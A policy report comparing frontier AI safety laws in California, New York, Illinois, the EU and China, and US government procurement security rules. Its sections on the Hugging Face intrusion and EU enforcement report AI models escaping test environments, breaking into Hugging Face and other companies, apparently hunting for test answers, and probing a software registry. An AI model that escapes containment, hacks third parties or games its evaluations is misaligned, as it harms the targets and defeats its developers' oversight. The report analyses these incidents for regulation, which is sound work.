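Suppose one company promises not to release a model that passes a certain hacking test until outsiders have confirmed its safeguards. A competitor promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then release equally capable models with no safeguards. The first company has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the danger is the same. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

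A company therefore has some reason to promise less or to make vague promises. Unlike the pipeline security regulator, California does not specify the results it wants or approve each company's plan.

The penalty F in the compliance condition is no longer zero for the specific promises a company makes. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest developers. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, so a court would have to decide whether a month without a promised safeguard is one violation or many. A public lawsuit might well hurt a company more than the fine.

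### SB 1047 and the laws in New York and Illinois

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely.

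The fines would have depended on the cost of the computing used to train the model. A first violation that hurt people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a fine of up to 10% of that cost, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The same objection could be made against SB 53, which he signed a year later, since it also covers only the largest models.

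New York's legislature also began with a stronger bill. As first passed, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it with amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The act will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

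Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which passed the state's House unanimously. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions, thresholds and structure are close to those of the other two laws. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
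| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
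| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The Illinois audit, which KPMG calls a compliance audit, checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a weak framework. Certifiers in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same problem. An annual audit should still raise the chance of detecting a broken promise, because detection under SB 53 depends heavily on luck.

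*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three enacted laws. It argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care is a partial counterexample, because it contains no technical detail that could go out of date. But a company might not learn what counted as reasonable until a court ruled on an accident.

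### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its framework. The company had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at the High level against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore California's AI safety law.

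The dispute is mostly about wording. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the report was meant to clarify it. The company told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53, because the model had not shown long-range autonomy in testing and OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

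Midas replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this. The company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. An earlier, less capable OpenAI model had also already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Midas argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the documents were ambiguous.

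The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding, fine or lawsuit is public. A court would have some reason to side with Midas. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a company's failure to follow its framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse OpenAI. Courts must also interpret the law liberally, in line with its purposes. But a judge might hesitate to fine a company for violating a sentence with two reasonable readings.

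An outside group could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published its framework and safety report, which counts in SB 53's favour. But the case also showed how hard it is to enforce a safety framework written by the company it binds. OpenAI issued its clarification with the release, too late for outsiders to object, and it designed the tests and chose the experts who judged whether the condition applied. A more precise framework would have been easier to enforce, but the law gives companies little reason to write one.

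### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

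According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state decided that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The decision is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody had stolen the weights, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its models.

It is less clear whether the incident fits the fourth kind, deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED reported that the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the models to leave the test environment. For the incident to be reportable, the state would still have needed to show that the models used deception against OpenAI and that catastrophic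 risk materially increased.

SB 1047 might well have covered the case. The bill counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as a safety incident, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and required companies to report incidents within 72 hours. In July Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was saying that Newsom should have gone with the original version.

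OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI suggested defining serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

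This definition fits the Hugging Face case well but may be too narrow. Another OpenAI model had recently escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. An escape like that might not qualify, because it can happen without compromising anyone's secrets. The proposal to cover models in training would achieve little on its own. SB 53's incident reports already indicate whether internal use was involved, and the requirement of death, injury or catastrophe was the main reason the Hugging Face case was not covered.

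Other states used laws that aren't specific to AI. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve its records and to stop prompting models to attempt advanced hacking in internal tests until it could do so safely. A long halt to such tests would make it harder for developers to find out what their models can do. The letter is not a court order, but it shows that a company can face legal trouble in states with no frontier AI law.

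### Rules that first produce evidence

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The fullest defence of that approach is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It starts from the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, the choice between acting too early and acting too late.

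The Carnegie report argues that a law can ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose what they do and why. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. If several companies publish how they test for hacking ability, for example, regulators can compare the methods and eventually require the best one. If a legislature had required a specific test in 2024, that test would probably be outdated by now.

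The report calls for more than SB 53 provides: better evaluators, enough information for the government about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, which may affect their view of the law.

Critics counter that SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom himself saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* adds that companies need not report the specifics of a looming danger before harm occurs, which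 leaves a vaguely defined group of employees to report them.

The Hugging Face case supports the critics even by the Carnegie report's own standard, because SB 53 was meant to produce evidence but did not require a report on one of the most informative incidents of the year. The public found out because the victim and then OpenAI chose to disclose it, which another company might not have done. Lawmakers could fix this by lowering the incident threshold, without setting any safety standard, so the case is a better argument against SB 53's definitions than against evidence-producing rules in general.

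A deeper problem is who will act on the evidence. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them. Investors read those disclosures because their own money is at stake. A hospital that might be attacked has usually bought nothing from the AI developer and cannot protect itself by reading the developer's safety framework, so the state has to act on the evidence for it.

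California has begun to do so. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047 (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Two months later his administration recommended that the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Supporters of the Carnegie approach can fairly say they had this sequence in mind, though public alarm over the hacks seems to have contributed more to it than anything companies filed under SB 53.

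### Federal efforts to displace state laws

SB 53 became a target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that a few large Democratic states are imposing costly rules on the whole country. The rules probably do have effects beyond those states, since a company is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas. But the objection that companies face a patchwork of rules is weaker for the three frontier laws than for state AI laws in general, because the three follow one template and a company can use largely the same framework for all of them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a "de facto national framework".

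In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways federal rules might override state ones.

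An executive order cannot override a state law. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and agency rules that Congress has authorised can do that, so each part of the order has to rely on authority outside the order itself.

In court, the task force could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A free-speech challenge might be more promising, because in 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The state could reply that a safety framework describes a company's precautions against physical harm, not its opinions on a political controversy, but no court has settled the question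 for AI.

The executive can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has allowed it, and the condition must be clear and related to the grant's purpose. No statute plainly puts either of the two agencies in charge of frontier AI safety, and an agency cannot displace state law in a field Congress has not given it authority over.

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, when officials began to take the security risks more seriously. SB 53 was still in force in December. Congress could preempt it, and a draft federal bill would do so for three years.

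SB 53 itself gives the federal executive branch two narrower ways to displace its requirements. California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict, even if it is only a guidance document. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Defense Department bought a model under a contract that forbade disclosure of the model's test results, the developer could leave those results out of its published report without breaking California law.

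## Binding rules in the European Union and China

California's law requires a developer to follow whatever safety framework it has written. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so following a weak framework is not enough to comply. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mostly covers what the chatbot writes and has little to do with hacking.

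### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Roughly, a systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could cause widespread harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

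A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, a power that the state laws do not give regulators.

The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of its location or revenue. Publishing the weights does not exempt a company, whereas the American testing framework initially left open-weight models out. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

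### The four duties

Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise while the model is still in development
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- give the model and the machines it runs on an adequate level of cybersecurity.

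The last duty covers the theft of weights, which Mascellino's account of the accord leaves out. But "adequate" and "serious incident" are vague standards. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that broke into a company and copied its files without damaging anything might not meet this definition.

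### A voluntary code under a binding law

The code of practice turns these duties into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each company writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and which ones it will accept. It then tests the model and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must send the AI Office a report on the model by release, though the office can allow a short delay. Outside evaluators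 must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Under the requirements on weights, a company names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including disloyal employees. It encrypts the weights, limits who can access them, keeps a register of where every copy is stored, and has its defences tested. These measures do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

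The code also sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under California's SB 53, the theft of weights is reportable only if someone is hurt.

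A company that signs gets a recognised way to show that it meets the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing does not prove compliance, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. In practice, it has to design its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate, without knowing in advance what the office will accept.

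The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These four companies have the same legal duties as the signatories for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU.

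Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This is partly true, since refusing means more work and probably more questions. But Meta refused in 2025 and no public penalty followed, so a large company can evidently withstand the pressure.

Like SB 53, the code has the weakness that each company decides which risks it finds acceptable. However, the Commission can reject a company's decision, so a vague framework that satisfies Californian law may not be enough in the EU.

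Signatories must also send the AI Office every update to their framework. Officials can then compare versions, which should help them find unannounced changes like those Zhu counted. The public may not be able to make the same comparison. Zhu found that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework listed its changes over four versions, but the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers could not check the list. Zhu recommends requiring companies to itemise each change, because a justification for changing a framework may not show what changed.

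### The Commission's powers since August 2, 2026

The Commission's powers increase in steps, somewhat like the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite. It can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines.

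EU evaluations can go much deeper than anything the June order provides for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the developer switch off logging of their activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train its next model on them. The Commission can appoint outside experts, whereas under the accord the company hires the auditor. When judging the experts' independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

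In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

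A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model and may submit its report on the day of the release. If the model is dangerous, the Commission can act only after the release, which is of little use once the weights are public.

Few staff would use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, and Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A full evaluation of one frontier model could occupy much of such a team. The chance of detection in the compliance condition therefore depends heavily on outside experts and companies' own reports.

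### First uses of the powers

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission began by formally asking more than 30 providers how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because of the intrusions they had disclosed in the summer. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions included whether the companies test models in environments the models cannot escape. On October 9 the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

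Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the European Commission's exchange with OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies, in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test, but Stanciuc's account of the planned investigations does not mention it.

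OpenAI's incident reports show how much the duty to report depends on the definition of "serious". The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not formally report a case from May in which, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. It also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading the duty rather narrowly, but also notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be.

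In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The EU still did better than California, which concluded that the same intrusion fell below its reporting threshold.

### The dispute over research and testing

Whether the Commission can punish either company depends partly on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover either set of intrusions because both happened during internal tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a company puts something on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

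The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Act's text gives this view some support, because the risks that developers must assess include those that stem from development, which they can hardly assess only after development has finished.

The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition poorly fits an accidental escape from a test that OpenAI meant to run in isolation, even though the escape involved a real company, Hugging Face.

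The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a more promising argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the dangers of models it was selling or about to sell, without having to treat the escape itself as the violation. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face test, had already gone to selected partners in late June, so the exemption may protect OpenAI less for Sol than for the unreleased model tested with it. The argument would be weakest for a model that a company never intended to release.

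If the companies' interpretation prevails, developers could run their most capable models internally for months with little EU oversight, even though the filters that block hacking are often off during tests. Even if the Commission's prevails, it may lack a useful remedy, because taking a model off the European market would not stop a test in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem, which would address what went wrong more directly.

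Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has sufficient powers but needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. The planned investigations would test that view. Even an unsuccessful case would be useful if a court clarified the exemption, although a judgment could take years.

### The high-risk rules are separate

News that the EU has postponed its AI rules usually refers to a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, delayed these duties. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and the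 later one to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The general-purpose duties depend on the model instead, and the postponement did not change them. A bank that uses one of OpenAI's models to score loan applications will have high-risk duties from December 2027, while OpenAI already has its own duties for the model. The delay does weaken security somewhat, because it postpones the requirement that high-risk systems resist tampering and attack.

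### China's assessment before public release

China has required an assessment since August 2023, when interim rules on generative AI took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system with other agencies. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice takes in most public chatbots. The process works roughly as follows:

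1. The company checks its training data and tests its model against a technical standard. The 2024 version required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.
2. It sends the results, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial branch of the regulator, which tests the service itself.
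3. The national office reviews the case and issues a filing number.
4. The company displays the model's name and number to users.

An app that simply calls a model already on file needs only a local registration. A company that needs a filing number and launches without one risks an order to suspend the service. This makes filing closer to a licence than anything in the EU's general-purpose rules or the June order, although the name sounds like a notification.

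China's 2024 standard for generative AI sorted 31 risks into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state; discrimination; commercial misconduct; violations of other people's rights; and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. It advised developers to watch for models that could write malware, but it set no test or pass mark for that ability.

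### Labels and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Since September 2025, companies have also had to give AI-generated text, images, sound and video both a label that users can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and mark suspicious content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one of the main causes of stricter enforcement in 2026. Mills reports that the CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules. Labels may help people recognise a faked video from a law-abiding service, but a fraudster who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them out.

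The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. But it does not specifically require AI developers to test models for hacking ability. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, a Communist Party newspaper article translated by Cowhig (2026), treats cybersecurity law as a way to protect AI's development, which matches the law's emphasis.

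The law also increased fines, to a maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for breaches of security duties that do especially grave damage, such as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure. This maximum is close to California's and far below what a large company could pay in the EU. An older clause forbids breaking into networks or supplying tools made for that purpose. Criminals who used an AI model to hack a hospital would clearly violate this clause, but the model's developer probably would not, since a general-purpose model has many other uses.

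China's rules therefore require more checking before release than the EU's, but for different things. A Chinese company can pass with a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, as long as it answers political questions acceptably. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. They also don't restrain someone abroad who downloads an open Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 and runs it without the filters that the company uses on its own service.

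This could change. Mills writes that the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, extends oversight to agents and open-source models. The 2024 edition already listed automated cyberattacks as an AI risk, but it was guidance with no penalties of its own. On hacking ability, the framework is probably better evidence of officials' concerns than of companies' obligations.

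### Compulsory filing and fast development

China's compulsory check before release did not stop its companies from developing AI quickly. The country had 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024. By October 31, 2026, it had 1,245, and another 955 apps and functions had local registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a public notice of completed filings. In September and October, 133 services completed filing, or about two a day. China's leading open models were also only months behind the frontier in the British hacking tests.

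It is harder to say whether the check slowed them down. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, when the first services received approval. Baidu may have spent some of those five months improving the product. The notice does not list refusals or waiting times, so it cannot show how long the process takes now or how many companies gave up. American chip restrictions have also held back Chinese developers, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of filing by comparing the two countries.

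The design of China's rules probably explains much of their compatibility with fast development. The filing requirement applies when a service opens to the public, so a company can train and improve its model while it waits. The tests are cheap and have published pass marks, so developers can prepare for them. An app that uses a model already on file gets a simpler procedure. The government also wants AI to spread. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, describes a policy that now stresses both practical use and comprehensive regulation.

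A government that wanted to check hacking ability could copy the timing of China's checks and the simpler procedure for apps, but the test itself would be much harder to copy. Officials can reuse thousands of questions about politics or discrimination with modest changes, whereas a demanding hacking test like AISI's Zero Energy takes months to build and can soon become too easy. They would also have good reason to keep its pass marks secret, as the US government does. China's experience is good evidence that compulsory filing can coexist with rapid development, but much weaker evidence that a compulsory test of dangerous capabilities would impose as little burden.

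## Government purchasing as a source of security requirements

A government usually needs a new law to impose duties on every AI developer, but it can set its own terms for what it buys. These terms, called procurement conditions, are requirements that a supplier must meet to sell to the government. A company that refuses them normally loses only the sale.

### From requirement to penalty

The agency writes the requirement into its request for bids or into the contract. The supplier then either attests in a signed statement that it complies or gets an outside assessor to certify that it does. If the agency later finds that the supplier did not comply, it can withhold payment or end the contract. For serious misconduct, it can exclude the supplier from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

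Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false attestation to get paid can also owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. If a court treated the whole price of a $50 million contract as the loss, the supplier could owe $150 million. California's SB 53, by comparison, allows at most $1 million per violation. In the compliance condition, the employee's reward raises the chance of detection, and the tripling raises the penalty. But the Act covers only deliberate lies, wilful ignorance and recklessness, so a supplier owes nothing under it for an honest mistake about its own security.

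### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Federal guidance on buying AI has mostly dealt with issues other than hacking and the theft of model weights. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and to make it easier to switch suppliers. Its December 2025 guidance required language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. This implemented a July presidential order, which also told agencies to charge suppliers for removing their models if they broke these terms and failed to fix the violation. An agency could attach the same penalty to a security requirement.

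The main security check is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which applies to cloud services. An outside assessor typically examines a service's logins, encryption, monitoring and other controls, and the government then decides whether to authorise it. Anthropic's Claude received authorisation at the strictest level, High, in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). FedRAMP assessors examine the service that hosts a model, not how well the model can hack. The check may not cover a copy of the weights on the developer's research computers.

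In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet from June, mentions the agreements but doesn't name the companies or give the security terms. It also describes a new presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to bring in models from several suppliers quickly. The agencies must also make sure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This requirement could protect military systems against hackers or disloyal engineers at the developer, but it could also delay repairs if the developer has to wait for permission to fix a security flaw.

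California set up a certification framework for its AI suppliers in the spring of 2026. Ropes & Gray points out that the framework applies only to companies that sell to the state, but such standards can quickly shape what other customers expect. A purchasing rule can also cover companies that SB 53 does not, since a small firm with a modest model may still want a state contract.

### Defence contractors and self-attestation

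It is too early to tell how well suppliers comply with these AI conditions, but cybersecurity rules for defence contractors have a much longer record. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to meet the NIST SP 800-171 standard. The version it uses has 110 requirements, such as multifactor logins and regular checks for known flaws.

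At first, contractors accepted the requirement by signing the contract, and hardly anyone checked whether they met it. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it had examined did not consistently use multifactor logins or strong passwords. Pentagon contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors' networks met the standard.

From late 2020, contractors had to grade their own security and report the result. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the score can fall well below zero. The engineering firm MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the firm that its real score was −142. The firm did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a false-claims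 case that a whistleblower had started. The case shows that a contractor could overstate its score by 246 points for more than two years, but not how common such errors are.

The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which had three levels:

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
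| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment or outside assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessment every three years |

Phase I of CMMC began in November 2025 and relied on self-assessment, with attestation a condition of winning a contract. According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a contractor at Level 2 needs at least 88 points, or 80% of the maximum, for conditional status. A company can therefore win work while some of its defences are still missing. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* explains that Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have required contractors with controlled unclassified information to pass an outside assessment.

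### Why the Pentagon suspended outside certification

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II, which was due to begin four months later. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the self-assessment rules would stay. Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the suspension covered the outside assessments at Level 2 and the government assessments at Level 3. A task force was to review the whole programme within 60 days.

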